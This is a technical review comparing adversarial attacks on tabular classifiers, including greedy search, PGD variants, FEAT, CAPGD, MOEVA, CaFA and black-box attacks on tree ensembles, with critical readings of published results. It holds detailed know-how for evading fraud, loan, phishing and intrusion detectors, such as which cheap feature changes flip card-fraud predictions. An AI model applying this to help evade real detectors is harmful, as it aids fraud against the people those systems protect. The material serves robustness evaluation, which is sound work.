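PGD needs continuous values, so Kireev and colleagues let it change a category partway. Moving a one-hot block halfway to another category costs half the price of the full switch. The attack starts from the original row and moves back within the cost budget after each of its n steps. In the conference paper, it finishes by projecting the result onto the valid rows. The pseudocode in the extended version omits this final projection.

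The comparison covers only TabNet, because PGD can't run on tree models. On the card payment data, the researchers set cost budgets of $10 and $30 and a break-even limit, and gave PGD either 100 or 1,000 steps. Universal Greedy had a higher success rate and a lower average cost under all three limits. The paper plots these results but doesn't list the figures, and it describes the Twitter results only as equivalent.

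The average cost includes only successful attacks, which usually flatters a weak attack, but PGD's average was still higher.

Kireev and colleagues warn that they "fundamentally cannot perform a fully apples-to-apples comparison", since earlier attacks on tabular data use different cost models. They built the baseline themselves, using LowProFool's idea of weighting features differently, and gave it one starting point and a fixed step size. It predates CAPGD, which in 2024 outperformed a graph search from the same family as Universal Greedy, though under an L2 budget. The paper also doesn't match the two attacks on queries or running time.

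### What invalid rows explain

Some of PGD's failures probably come from fractional categories. Switching the card type costs $20, so with a $10 budget PGD can move it at most halfway. If PGD also spends on other features, the card type moves less than halfway, and the nearest valid row has the original card. The final projection then removes the fractional change, even if that change raised the loss.

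The paper does not report how many of PGD's outputs were invalid, or how many stopped fooling TabNet once the projection made them valid. It reports that Universal Greedy did better even when PGD produced valid examples, so invalid rows may not account for the whole gap. An evaluator could find out by counting PGD's successes before the projection, after it, and after excluding rows that exceed the budget.

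The step size is another possible cause. Each step has an L1 length of 2ε/n, where ε is the budget in dollars and n is the number of steps, but a switch between one-hot columns has a length of 2 whatever it costs. With a $10 budget and 100 steps, each step is 0.2 long, so ten steps in the same direction complete a switch. If the break-even attack uses the same rule, a $2,000 payment makes each of 100 steps 40 long, which is 20 times the length of a switch. With 1,000 steps, each would still be 4 long, or twice the length of a switch.

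The cost budget does little to stop this for cheap features. Moving the device columns from (1, 0) to (−9, 10) has a relaxed cost of only $1, and the published algorithm does not keep the columns between 0 and 1. The model's gradient at such a point gives little information about the effect of a real change of device. Smaller steps and clipping might therefore have made PGD stronger, even if it handled validity in the same way.

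The card data also suits greedy search, because all three changeable features are categorical and have few combinations. For example, 3 devices, 60 email domains and 5 card types would give 900 possible rows. Testing all of them would take fewer queries than the number of steps in the longer PGD run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PGD, as adapted, is a poor choice for changing a few categorical features with priced changes, but weak evidence about tables with many numeric features.

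### The gap to the cheapest example

The researchers measured how much money Universal Greedy wastes by comparing its costs with the minimum that uniform-cost search finds. On TabNet, Universal Greedy's examples cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Over all three models, the mean ratio was 1.80 and the median was 1, and a few examples cost more than 100 times the minimum.

Changing the device costs $0.10, the email domain $0.20 and the card type $20. A ratio above 100, as in those extreme cases, is therefore possible only if a new device or a new email domain alone would have been enough and Universal Greedy ended up changing the card type. This could happen if it changed the device first, because that looked like better value, and changing the email domain was then no longer enough to flip the prediction.

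Because of these prices, the experiments covered fewer distinct budgets than they appear to. Budgets of $1, $3 and $10 all allow a new device and a new email domain but no change of card type. All three changes together cost $20.30, so a budget of $30 allows the same changes as an unlimited one. The success rates for these two budgets should therefore match, and they do with queues of 10 and 100 rows. With a queue of one row, however, the paper reports 56.6 per cent for $30 and 68.2 per cent for no limit. The 68.2 per cent figure may be an error, since the researchers describe the success rates for all queue sizes as equal to within a percentage point.

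Subtracting the old score from the new one before dividing by the price made a modest difference. Universal Greedy, which does this, broke an average of 45.3 per cent of card payments across the three models on a $10 budget. A simpler rule that divides the new score by the price broke 42.4 per cent. On the Twitter data, the two rules were within 0.4 percentage points of each other under every limit.

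### Search methods on card fraud

Melo and colleagues (2023) tested search methods against a LightGBM model, a set of gradient-boosted trees, trained on a payment network's own data. The full dataset has about 180 million transactions, of which they kept the 34 million or so made without a physical card. After interviewing fraud experts, they priced changes on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Change | Cost |
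|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number, same card features | 33 |
| Entirely new card | 49 |

They compared forward stepwise search, which they call greedy search, with random search and two versions of coordinate search. Random search generated 500 independent candidates per payment and succeeded if any of them flipped the prediction. One version of coordinate search kept the value with the lowest fraud score, and the other kept the value with the best ratio of score change to cost.

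Random search succeeded about 20 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the cost limit. Its success rate jumped clearly where a new card number became affordable, and again where an entirely new card did. Greedy search beat random search under nearly all limits and coordinate search only under the loosest, although the cost-aware version was the better of the two under most limits.

The prices may explain why coordinate search did badly. If the limit is 50 and the search first spends 26 on changing the amount, the remaining 24 is not enough for a new card number. The search can't undo the first change, because that would raise the fraud score. The order matters less under the loosest limit in this comparison, 82, because all the available changes together cost exactly that much. The researchers had left out changes of time because they quadrupled the running time.

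The amount of search is harder to compare because the paper gives no evaluation counts for coordinate or greedy search. It says only that greedy search is expected to need more evaluations and to converge more slowly. If the features have 100 candidate values in total, five rounds of greedy search take up to 500 evaluations, about as many as random search used, while one sweep of coordinate search takes 100. With a finer grid, greedy search would have used more evaluations than random search, and its lead would be less impressive.

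Melo and colleagues did not test a gradient-based attack, so their results help in choosing a search method but not in deciding whether search beats gradients. They mention FGSM and PGD as related work and leave a comparison with white-box training to future research.

### FEAT: gradients for the shortlist, a bandit for the search

Greedy search wastes most of its queries on features that hardly affect the prediction. Bao and colleagues (2022) addressed this with FEAT, short for Fast and Effective Adversarial aTtack, which combines the two families. It works as follows:

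1. Treat the category indicators as continuous, compute the gradient and shortlist the L features with the largest slopes.
2. Test changes to each shortlisted feature and record a reward, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, plus 1. A reward above 1 means that the classifier is wrong.
3. Use a bandit algorithm to choose a feature, change it and update its reward. Repeat this τ times.
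4. Recompute the gradient on the altered row and return to step 1, until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit on changes or time.

In step 3, the bandit chooses the feature with the highest value of

B = r̄ + √(α · v · log t / n) + log t / n.

Here r̄ is the feature's average reward, v is the variance of its rewards, n is how often the attack has tried it, t is the number of rounds so far, and α controls exploration. Suppose t is 10 and the rewards don't vary. A feature tried six times, with an average reward of 0.80, scores 0.80 + 2.30/6 = 1.18. A feature tried once, with a reward of 0.60, scores 0.60 + 2.30 = 2.90, so the attack tries it again. Forward stepwise search would prefer the first feature. The bandit's second try can reveal a change that became useful only after other changes.

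FEAT also uses far fewer queries. In the earlier example of 40 features with ten values each, suppose FEAT shortlists five features and makes two changes per round. Each round takes 5 × 10 + 2 = 52 queries, so five changes take three rounds, or about 156 queries and three gradient computations. Plain forward stepwise search takes 1,900 queries, and the version that re-tests subsets takes 11,420.

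### FEAT against greedy and gradient-guided attacks

Bao and colleagues compared five attacks on restaurant and shop reviews, network incidents, malware reports and health records. Their greedy baseline re-tests subsets. The gradient-guided greedy search does the same, but only on a shortlist of features chosen by gradient, and the gradient attack uses gradients to choose replacement values. They also ran FEAT's bandit on randomly chosen features to isolate the effect of the shortlist.

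The table gives success rates and average running times per row. Every attack on a dataset had the same limit on changed features, shown in brackets.

| Attack | Reviews (6) | Network (5) | Malware (14) | Health (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 97%, 0.52 s | 80%, 136 s | 88%, 435 s | 84%, 482 s |
| Gradient-guided greedy | 96%, 1.25 s | 77%, 1.99 s | 80%, 360 s | 94%, 27.5 s |
| Gradient attack | 78%, 0.15 s | 59%, 21.2 s | 67%, 3.51 s | 94%, 2.34 s |
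| Bandit, random features | 90%, 0.14 s | 74%, 19.5 s | 87%, 3.65 s | 94%, 167 s |
| FEAT | 97%, 0.14 s | 92%, 0.28 s | 91%, 2.89 s | 94%, 0.35 s |

On the network and malware data, FEAT had the highest success rate and the shortest running time, so extra computation can't explain its lead. On the other two datasets, it matched the best success rate and took no longer than any other attack.

The gradient shortlist helps more when the features influence the model unevenly. In the network data, one of the 20 features shifts the classifier's score by more than 0.5 on average when changed, and each of the others shifts it by less than 0.2. A random shortlist can miss the important feature, and the bandit's success rate was 18 points lower without the gradient. In the malware data, all 5,000 features have nearly the same average effect, so a random shortlist is almost as good, and the gap was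 only 4 points.

Exploration also affects FEAT's success rate. On the network data, the rate was 81 per cent with α set to zero, which removes the variance term from the bandit's formula. That is about the same as greedy search's 80 per cent. With α at 2 or more, FEAT's rate rose to 92 or 93 per cent. The gradient shortlist therefore explains most of the time saved on this dataset, while FEAT's higher success rate seems to depend on the variance term.

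Small differences in the table mean little. When the researchers raised the limit on the reviews from six changes to eight, greedy search's success rate fell from 97 to 95 per cent, although the higher limit permits every attack that the lower one does. The running times are also imprecise. On the network data, raising the limit from five changes to six cut greedy search's average time from 136 to 56 seconds, while its queries rose from 37,000 to 70,000. FEAT took 0.28 seconds under both limits, so its speed advantage is much too large for this imprecision to reverse.

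FEAT averaged 111 queries on the network data, where each feature has 1,103 possible values. By the paper's own formula, testing every value of a single feature would take about ten times as many queries, so the implementation must examine fewer values, perhaps by stopping as soon as the prediction flips or by using the gradient to choose values too.

These results are from 2022 and cover recurrent and convolutional networks. Of the four datasets, only the malware data is an ordinary table. The others are sequences of words, incident logs or medical visits. FEAT also counts changes without pricing them, so changing the type of card would use as much of its limit as changing the email domain.

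FEAT needs gradients from the target, so it could not run directly on a model like Melo and colleagues' LightGBM detector, whereas the bandit with random features needs only scores. On the malware data, the bandit came within a point of greedy search in less than a hundredth of the time, and on the health records it beat greedy search by ten points in about a third of the time. Part of FEAT's lead over greedy search therefore comes from a poor baseline, and the study did not compare FEAT with a plain forward stepwise search.

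## Comparisons on neural networks with feature constraints

Greedy search beat an adapted PGD on card payment data where each change had a price. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues found almost the reverse on tables with many numeric features and rules relating them. Their gradient-based attack, CAPGD, was stronger than BF* in 14 of 20 settings and weaker in 3. BF* is a graph search from the same family as Universal Greedy. The two studies used different budgets, different data and gradient-based attacks of very different quality, and any of these could explain why their results differ.

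### Four datasets and five networks

| Data | Rows | Features | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| LendingClub loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 10 |
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| Intensive-care survival | 91,713 | 186 | 30 |

Five kinds of network were trained on each dataset. TabTransformer uses attention to encode categorical features, and TabNet uses it to select which features to use at each of several steps. RLN (regularization learning network) learns a separate penalty for each weight, which leaves few active connections. STG (stochastic gates) learns which features to switch off. VIME learns from unlabelled rows before it learns to classify.

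The attacks targeted only correctly classified rows of the critical class: phishing addresses, rejected loans, botnet traffic and patients who died. An altered row counted as a success only if it was misclassified, stayed within an L2 distance of 0.5 of the original and satisfied every feature constraint.

Each attack kept the same settings throughout. CAPGD ran for 10 iterations and MOEVA for 100 generations. BF* divided each numeric feature into 150 bins and ran for at most 100 iterations. CAA, which runs CAPGD first and then MOEVA on the remaining rows, used the same settings for both.

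### Results in 20 settings

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with running times in brackets, for four contrasting settings.

| Data and network | No attack | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 (1 s) | 93.2 (33 s) | 18.2 (75 s) | 8.9 (17 s) |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 55.5 (3 s) | 53.0 (191 s) | 55.4 (60 s) | 53.6 (57 s) |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 (7 s) | 13.0 (816 s) | 0.0 (157 s) | 0.0 (182 s) |
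| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 (5 s) | 73.1 (10,472 s) | 13.9 (77 s) | 5.3 (25 s) |

An evaluator who tested only the phishing network would conclude that graph search is useless, and one who tested only TabNet on botnet traffic would conclude the same of gradients. Averages over the five networks show how much the ranking depends on the dataset:

| Data | No attack | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA |
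|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 93.4 | 34.3 | 92.7 | 34.8 | 27.6 |
| Loans | 67.7 | 18.3 | 50.9 | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| Botnet | 95.9 | 95.9 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Intensive care | 76.5 | 47.3 | 73.3 | 53.8 | 45.2 |

Counting the individual settings gives these results:

| Comparison | First attack stronger | Equal | Second attack stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPGD and BF* | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| CAPGD and MOEVA | 10 | 2 | 8 |
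| MOEVA and BF* | 17 | 2 | 1 |

BF* beat CAPGD by 83.1 percentage points for TabNet on the botnet data, but by only 2.5 points for STG on the loan data and 0.3 for RLN on the botnet data. CAPGD and MOEVA had nearly equal results for VIME on the phishing data (56.3 ± 0.1 and 56.5 ± 0.9) and for STG on the loan data (55.5 ± 0.2 and 55.4 ± 0.2). If these count as ties, CAPGD leads MOEVA by nine settings to seven. CAPGD won all five intensive-care settings and none of the botnet settings, so a different choice of datasets could easily reverse that lead.

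CAA had the lowest robust accuracy, alone or tied, in every setting except STG on the loan data. According to the paper's abstract, CAA outperforms all existing attacks in 17 settings. In the results table, it does so in 14, and the count reaches 17 only if three exact ties with MOEVA on the botnet data are included.

### Running times and overlap

CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds per setting, MOEVA 48 to 165 seconds, and BF* between 12 seconds and almost three hours. CAPGD was faster than BF* on average in every setting, so extra computing time can't explain its 14 wins. MOEVA was faster than BF* in 12 of its 17 wins. MOEVA took longer in the other five, four of which were on the phishing data, and BF* might have caught up if given the same time.

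Across the 20 settings, Simonetto and colleagues found 477 rows that only CAPGD broke, 953 that only MOEVA broke and 5 that only BF* broke. The 477 are about 7 per cent of the rows that CAPGD broke. MOEVA, BF* or both also broke the other 93 per cent, but far more slowly.

The five rows that only BF* broke all come from STG on the loan data, the only setting where BF* beat CAA. The comparison may slightly understate what BF* adds. The researchers pooled successes from five random seeds for the gradient-based attacks. If they did the same in this comparison, CAPGD and MOEVA had five attempts at each row, while BF*, whose results did not vary between runs, had only one.

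### What more search changed

CAPGD did not succeed on any botnet row, even with more time. CAA's botnet results were the same whether its first stage ran for 5 iterations or 100. Running MOEVA for longer completely changed the results for two of the five networks. The table gives robust accuracy under CAA on the botnet data.

| Network | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
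| RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabNet | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

RLN had the highest robust accuracy of the five networks after 50 generations, but this fell to zero after 1,000 generations, or about 100,000 queries per row. Robust accuracy on the phishing data also fell with more search. Between 100 and 1,000 generations, it went from 49.5 to 28.5 per cent for VIME and from 11.0 to 0.3 per cent for TabNet.

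Running MOEVA for more generations can also make it weaker. On the loan data, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 7.9 per cent after 100 generations to 10.5 per cent after 1,000. The researchers attribute this to MOEVA's selection step, which can discard a successful row in favour of one closer to the original. With a population ten times as large, the success rate no longer fell, but the run took 3.4 times as long. Storing every successful row as soon as it appeared would avoid the problem without the larger population.

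To find out why CAPGD failed on the botnet data, the researchers divided the 360 relations into four groups. Two groups each contain a single equation, which involves 90 features and requires two packet totals to be equal. The third contains 34 limits on average packet size, and the fourth contains 324 inequalities between statistics such as minimums, maximums and sums. Removing any one group did not help CAPGD. When CAPGD had to satisfy only the packet-size limits, VIME fell to 0.0 per cent and TabNet to 31.4 per cent, but when it had to satisfy only one of the equations, it again had no successful attacks.

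The form of the equations probably explains this. CAPGD's repair step recalculates a feature only if an equation has that single feature on its left-hand side. Both packet equations set one sum equal to another, so the repair step, as the paper defines it, doesn't apply to them. The penalty would then have to make the two sums exactly equal, which gradient steps rarely do.

STG stayed at 95.3 per cent under both CAPGD and CAA in all of these tests, even with only one equation to satisfy, so the constraints don't explain its apparent robustness. It may be truly robust within this budget, or both attacks may fail on it for the same reason.

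### Adversarially trained networks

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked rows so that it will resist similar attacks. Simonetto and colleagues retrained the networks on examples from PGD and attacked them with CAA. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining for six of the networks.

| Data and network | No attack | Under CAA |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 → 93.9 | 8.9 → 56.7 |
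| Phishing, TabNet | 93.4 → 99.5 | 11.0 → 91.8 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 → 73.9 | 7.9 → 70.3 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 → 65.5 | 2.4 → 10.4 |
| Loans, TabNet | 67.4 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
| Intensive care, RLN | 77.5 → 78.0 | 60.9 → 66.6 |

These figures cover only the critical class, so the largest improvements are hard to interpret. A network that labelled every address as phishing would score 100 per cent with or without an attack. TabNet's 99.5 per cent on the phishing data may partly reflect a shift towards predicting the critical class, just as its 0.0 per cent on the loan data reflects a shift the other way. With synthetic rows added to the training data, five of the networks scored exactly 100.0 per cent under CAA. That looks more like a constant prediction than perfect robustness, but this is an inference because the paper does not give these networks' accuracy on the other class.

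The botnet figures also need caution, because the paper does not report results for the retrained networks after 1,000 generations. Retraining raised VIME from 40.8 to 94.0 per cent, but the undefended RLN also scored 94.0 per cent after 100 generations and then fell to zero after 1,000.

### CaFA: database constraints in a gradient-based attack

Simonetto and colleagues wrote their constraints by hand. CaFA, which Ben-Tov and colleagues developed, extracts them from the training data with a database tool. The tool looks for denial constraints, rules about pairs of rows that list conditions which can't all be true together. For example, in data on a bank's marketing calls, a customer whom the bank has never called before can't have a recorded outcome from an earlier campaign. If x′ is a training row for a customer with no earlier calls and the outcome "unknown", the rule is

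not (x.calls = x′.calls and x.outcome ≠ x′.outcome).

The tool accepts a rule if at most 1 per cent of the training data violates it, so a few faulty records don't exclude a useful rule. CaFA then ranks the rules and keeps 5,000, each with one training row as x′.

To check these rules on the bank data, the researchers deliberately broke constraints they knew to be true in real rows. The mined rules detected 75.1 per cent of the violations. However, only 88.3 per cent of the real, unaltered rows satisfied all of the rules, so the "feasible" rows in the study are not quite the same as the rows that could exist.

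CaFA's attack, TabPGD, adapts PGD to mixed feature types. Each step works as follows:

1. Move every numeric feature in the direction that raises the loss, by an amount in proportion to its range.
2. Round the features that must be whole numbers.
3. Add the new slopes for each category to a running total, and select the category with the highest total.
4. Return each ordered feature to within one-thirtieth of its range from the original value.
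5. Stop if the network's prediction is wrong.

The running totals in step 3 keep small gradient steps from being lost in rounding. Many small steps in the same direction can together change the category, and the row always holds exactly one category.

An optional extension reduces the number of changed features. It runs TabPGD up to 30 times and, after each run, freezes the feature with the lowest g · δ / R, where g is the slope, δ the change and R the feature's range. This is greedy search in reverse, because it starts with many changes and removes the least useful one each time.

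Finally, CaFA passes the row to a constraint solver, which keeps most features fixed and searches for values of the others that satisfy the mined rules. The solver does not use the network, so a repair can undo the attack. On phishing data, TabPGD without the extension made a plain neural network (MLP) misclassify 99.8 per cent of rows, but only 19.3 per cent were both misclassified and consistent with the rules. After the solver's repairs, the network misclassified 78.5 per cent, and the share that met both conditions rose to 67.0 per cent.

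### CaFA against PGD, CPGD and MOEVA

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared the attacks on samples of 1,000 rows from three datasets. The table shows the feasible success rate against MLPs, which is the percentage of rows that both fool the network and satisfy the mined rules. The researchers also ran PGD's rows through the solver.

| Data | CaFA | CaFA with fewer changes | PGD | CPGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
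| Phishing | 67.0 | 58.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 43.5 |
| Bank marketing | 28.4 | 27.3 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Adult census | 32.5 | 32.4 | 8.5 | 25.4 | 20.5 |

The researchers compared only two attacks against TabNet, MOEVA and CaFA with fewer changes. CaFA had a higher feasible success rate than MOEVA on all three datasets: 44.1 per cent versus 37.3 on the phishing data, 17.6 versus 12.6 on the bank data and 43.7 versus 30.7 on the census data.

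The next table compares how much the successful attacks on the MLPs changed the inputs. Each entry gives the average number of changed features, followed by the largest change to an ordered feature as a share of its range. The paper reports neither measure for CPGD.

| Data | CaFA with fewer changes | PGD | MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 3.1; 2% | not given | 2.0; 20% |
| Bank marketing | 4.1; 1.2% | 7.9; 16% | 2.8; 7% |
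| Adult census | 3.2; 1.1% | 9.7; 1% | 6.0; 9% |

CaFA's advantage over MOEVA is clearest on the census data, where CaFA succeeded more often with fewer and smaller changes. On the other two datasets, MOEVA changed fewer features but changed them by much larger amounts. CaFA was also faster, so extra computing time does not explain its advantage.

The poor results of PGD and CPGD are less informative. Ben-Tov and colleagues gave both attacks an L∞ budget of 100 and a step size of 1 on normalised features. If the normalisation divides by the standard deviation, each step moves every feature by a full standard deviation, which will break many relations. CaFA could move ordered features by only a thirtieth of their range, although it could switch categories freely. We also can't use the comparison to rank greedy search against gradient-based attacks, because it leaves out CAPGD, CAA and every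 kind of forward greedy or graph search.

Without access to the mined rules, reducing the number of changed features raised TabPGD's feasible success rate from 19.3 to 47.4 per cent on the phishing data, from 9.9 to 16.0 on the bank data and from 16.3 to 20.4 on the census data. Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest that changing fewer features disturbs fewer dependencies. A greedy search that changes one feature at a time should have the same advantage, even without information about those dependencies.

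Feasible success rates also depend heavily on the rules. On the bank data, CaFA's rate was about 78 per cent with a poor set of mined rules and about 30 per cent with a much better one. Even the better rules can miss what matters in practice. When the researchers tried to rebuild 11 real phishing sites to match the attacks' altered rows, up to about 55 per cent of them evaded the detector. Adding the mined rules did no better than only limiting the number of changes.

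### Why the gradient baseline matters

The target network does not explain why the 2024 result differs from that of Kireev and colleagues in 2023. Both studies attacked TabNet, and in 2024 CAPGD beat BF* on it by at least 62.9 percentage points on the phishing and intensive-care data.

A more likely reason is the quality of the gradient-based attack, and the 2024 results allow a direct test. Simonetto and colleagues also ran CPGD, the older attack with very short steps, on the same networks under the same budget. BF* beats CPGD in 12 settings, ties in 4 and loses in 4. Average robust accuracy over the 20 settings is 82.6 per cent under CPGD, 74.0 under BF* and 49.0 under CAPGD. If the researchers had used only CPGD as the gradient-based attack, they would have found greedy search stronger, as in 2023.

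Even without its adaptive step size, CAPGD still beats BF* in the same 14 settings, so a simpler gradient-based attack is enough to win in them.

The 2023 PGD baseline used a fixed step size that was far too large under some budgets, so a better baseline would probably have narrowed greedy search's lead. But it could hardly have reversed the result on the card payments, because Universal Greedy's successful examples against TabNet already cost little more than the minimum.

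### A budget that rewards many small changes

The type of budget helps explain that. Suppose the score is linear with slopes g₁ to g_d, and changing feature i by one unit costs p_i. The largest possible rise in the score under each kind of budget is

- ε · max(|g_i| / p_i) for a cost budget,
- ε · √(g₁² + … + g_d²) for an L2 budget.

Under the cost budget, the attacker does best by spending everything on the feature with the most progress per dollar, which is the rule Universal Greedy follows. The best attack under the L2 budget moves every feature in proportion to its slope, as a gradient step does. With 63 features and equal slopes of 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 allows a rise of 3.97 if the attack changes all of them, but only 0.5 if it changes one.

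BF* could make 63 small changes in a row. But if it ranks rows by the network's score, the best first move is usually the largest one, which uses up the budget on a single feature. This is an inference, because the paper does not specify BF*'s scoring rule.

MOEVA also uses no gradients, yet it beat BF* in 17 settings with the same L2 budget and constraints. The lack of gradients alone therefore does not explain BF*'s weakness. MOEVA can combine small changes to many features and pass through invalid rows on the way to a valid one.

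However, the number of features alone does not predict the results. BF* did better on the intensive-care data, which has 186 features, than on the phishing data, which has 63. It also made TabNet misclassify most rows of the botnet data, which has 756 features. TabNet was unusually fragile on that data, since CAA reduced its accuracy to 0.0 per cent even with half the budget, so an attack may not have needed many changes.

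The L2 budget also ruled out category switches in unscaled one-hot columns, the moves that suit greedy search best. In the card-payment experiment, every available change was a switch of this kind. The 2024 study tested larger values of ε only with CAA, so it can't show whether BF* would recover if the budget allowed category switches.

### Grid, stopping rule and constraints

A coarse value grid could have handicapped BF*, depending on how the researchers scaled the features. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, 150 equal bins are about 0.007 apart, which is fine enough for a budget of 0.5. But standardised income spans about 141 standard deviations on the raw LendingClub range, so equal bins would be 0.94 apart and BF* could try only one or two incomes within the budget. The grid is still unlikely to be the main cause, because BF* got some of its best results on the loan data. The card-payment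 attack of 2023 needed no grid.

The limit of 100 iterations is also a weak explanation for BF*'s results on the phishing data, where it did worst, because 100 iterations are enough to change each of the 63 features once. The running times suggest that BF* often stopped well before the limit. Scoring 63 features with 150 values each for 100 iterations would take about 945,000 queries per row, more than 90 times as many as MOEVA made. Yet BF* took 33 seconds against TabTransformer, while MOEVA took 75. Against RLN on the botnet data, BF* took only 12 seconds.

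BF* may have stopped early because it ran out of candidates within the budget, or because it found an invalid row that fooled the network. The second explanation is plausible because Simonetto and colleagues list BF* as unable to handle relations between features. This problem did not arise for Kireev and colleagues, whose changeable features were independent.

The number of constraints alone cannot explain the reversal. BF* did worst on the phishing data, which has only 14 relations, and two of its three wins over CAPGD came on the botnet data, which has 360. Changing few features may have helped BF* keep those relations intact, as it did for TabPGD. The 2024 paper does not report how many of BF*'s rows fooled the network before the validity check, so it is unclear whether BF* failed to find adversarial examples or found impossible ones and stopped.

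## Comparisons on tree ensembles and tabular foundation models

CAPGD beat BF* on neural networks, which have gradients to follow. Tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost, which are common in fraud and intrusion detection, have no useful gradients. A gradient-based attack on them has to estimate slopes from queries or use another model's gradients.

### A tree with one split

Suppose a tree asks a single question: is the stated income at least $50,000? If not, the rejection score is 0.80, and if so, it is 0.30. The applicant states $45,000. An attacker can estimate the slope by raising the income slightly and dividing the change in score by the change in income, a method known as finite differences. With a probe of $100, the estimate is

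(0.80 − 0.80) / 100 = 0.

According to this estimate, income has no influence, but raising the stated income from $45,000 to $50,000 flips the decision. That increase is 0.08 standard deviations in the LendingClub data.

The estimate also depends on the size of the probe. From an income of $49,950, a $10 probe gives zero again, but a $100 probe crosses the threshold and gives a slope of −0.005 per dollar. At that slope, another $200 of income would lower the score by 1.0, twice the drop the tree can produce.

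Greedy search doesn't need a slope. If it tries incomes in steps of $2,500, its second candidate is $50,000, and the prediction flips.

### Searching the whole range of a feature

An ensemble combines many trees, so its output has more jumps than a single tree's, but it is still constant between them. An evaluator who can read the thresholds therefore needs to test only one permitted value of each feature in each interval between neighbouring thresholds, and a finer grid could not find a better change to that feature. XGBoost with 200 trees of depth 6 has at most 200 × 63 = 12,600 splits, so the first round of forward stepwise search takes at most 12,600 queries. An evaluator who can't read the thresholds has to use a grid.

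Greedy search is exact only for single changes, so it can miss combinations of changes. With 200 trees, though, some single change will often move the total score a little, which gives the search more guidance than one tree would. Greedy search should therefore suit tree ensembles better than small finite differences do, but this is an inference from how trees work and has no experimental result behind it here.

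### ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump

Rajhans and Khawarey tested three attacks that need no gradients from the target. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates a slope for each feature by finite differences, then changes each feature according to the sign of its slope. Square Attack is the random block search described earlier.

HopSkipJump uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts from a row that the model already assigns to another class and searches along the line to the original row until it finds the decision boundary. It then samples small random changes around that point and uses the resulting labels to estimate which direction leads across the boundary. It takes a step and repeats. This can work on trees because the label changes at the boundary even though the score is flat on either side.

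The targets were random forests and XGBoost models on four security datasets. The table shows the Robustness Index for L∞ budgets of up to 0.3 standard deviations. A lower index means a stronger attack.

| Data | Model | Accuracy, no attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
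| UNSW-NB15 traffic | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 traffic | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021 traffic | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

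XGBoost appears almost perfectly robust on the phishing data when tested only with ZOO. Over five random seeds, the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost averaged 0.53 to 0.58 on every dataset, with standard deviations of at most 0.035.

Square Attack beat ZOO with fewer queries. It used 150, while ZOO used 20 × (d + 1) for each budget on a table with d features, which is 220 on the smallest table and 980 on the phishing data. Square Attack's win is therefore conclusive if the standard is a stronger attack with less search. HopSkipJump had eight iterations with 20 gradient samples each, a small allowance for 40 or more features, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform with more.

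The samples were also small, with 300 rows for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. An accuracy of 50 per cent measured on 120 rows has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the difference between 0.793 and 0.805 for the phishing forest could easily be due to chance.

### More queries, but the same small probe

Rajhans and Khawarey tested whether ZOO would recover with more queries. On the phishing data, raising the share of features it probed from 12 to 100 per cent left XGBoost's index at 0.970. In a separate test on 50 rows, raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 (9,800 queries per row and budget) left the index at 0.920. On UNSW-NB15, however, probing more features helped, lowering the index from 0.964 to 0.852.

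The paper concludes that ZOO's failure is intrinsic to XGBoost's flat surface, but these tests varied the number of probes but not their size. A probe long enough to reach the next threshold would return a non-zero difference, and a search that tried several such probes per feature and kept the best would be a greedy coordinate search. The experiment therefore shows that small finite differences fail on XGBoost, but it doesn't establish that changing one feature at a time fails.

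The researchers attribute ZOO's better results on random forests to averaging, which they say smooths the decision boundary. But a forest's output is also constant between thresholds, and their forests had deeper trees than their XGBoost models. On the phishing data, a forest tree of depth 12 could have up to 4,095 splits, against 63 for an XGBoost tree of depth 6. More thresholds make a small probe more likely to cross one, so depth may matter as much as the type of ensemble.

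### Changes that no real row could contain

The attacks enforced no feature constraints, which may determine the result on the phishing data. The paper describes the 48 phishing features as binary or ternary. A 0/1 column has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its two values are at least two standard deviations apart. If a column has three equally spaced values, neighbouring values are at least one standard deviation apart. A budget of 0.3 is therefore too small to change any of these values into another.

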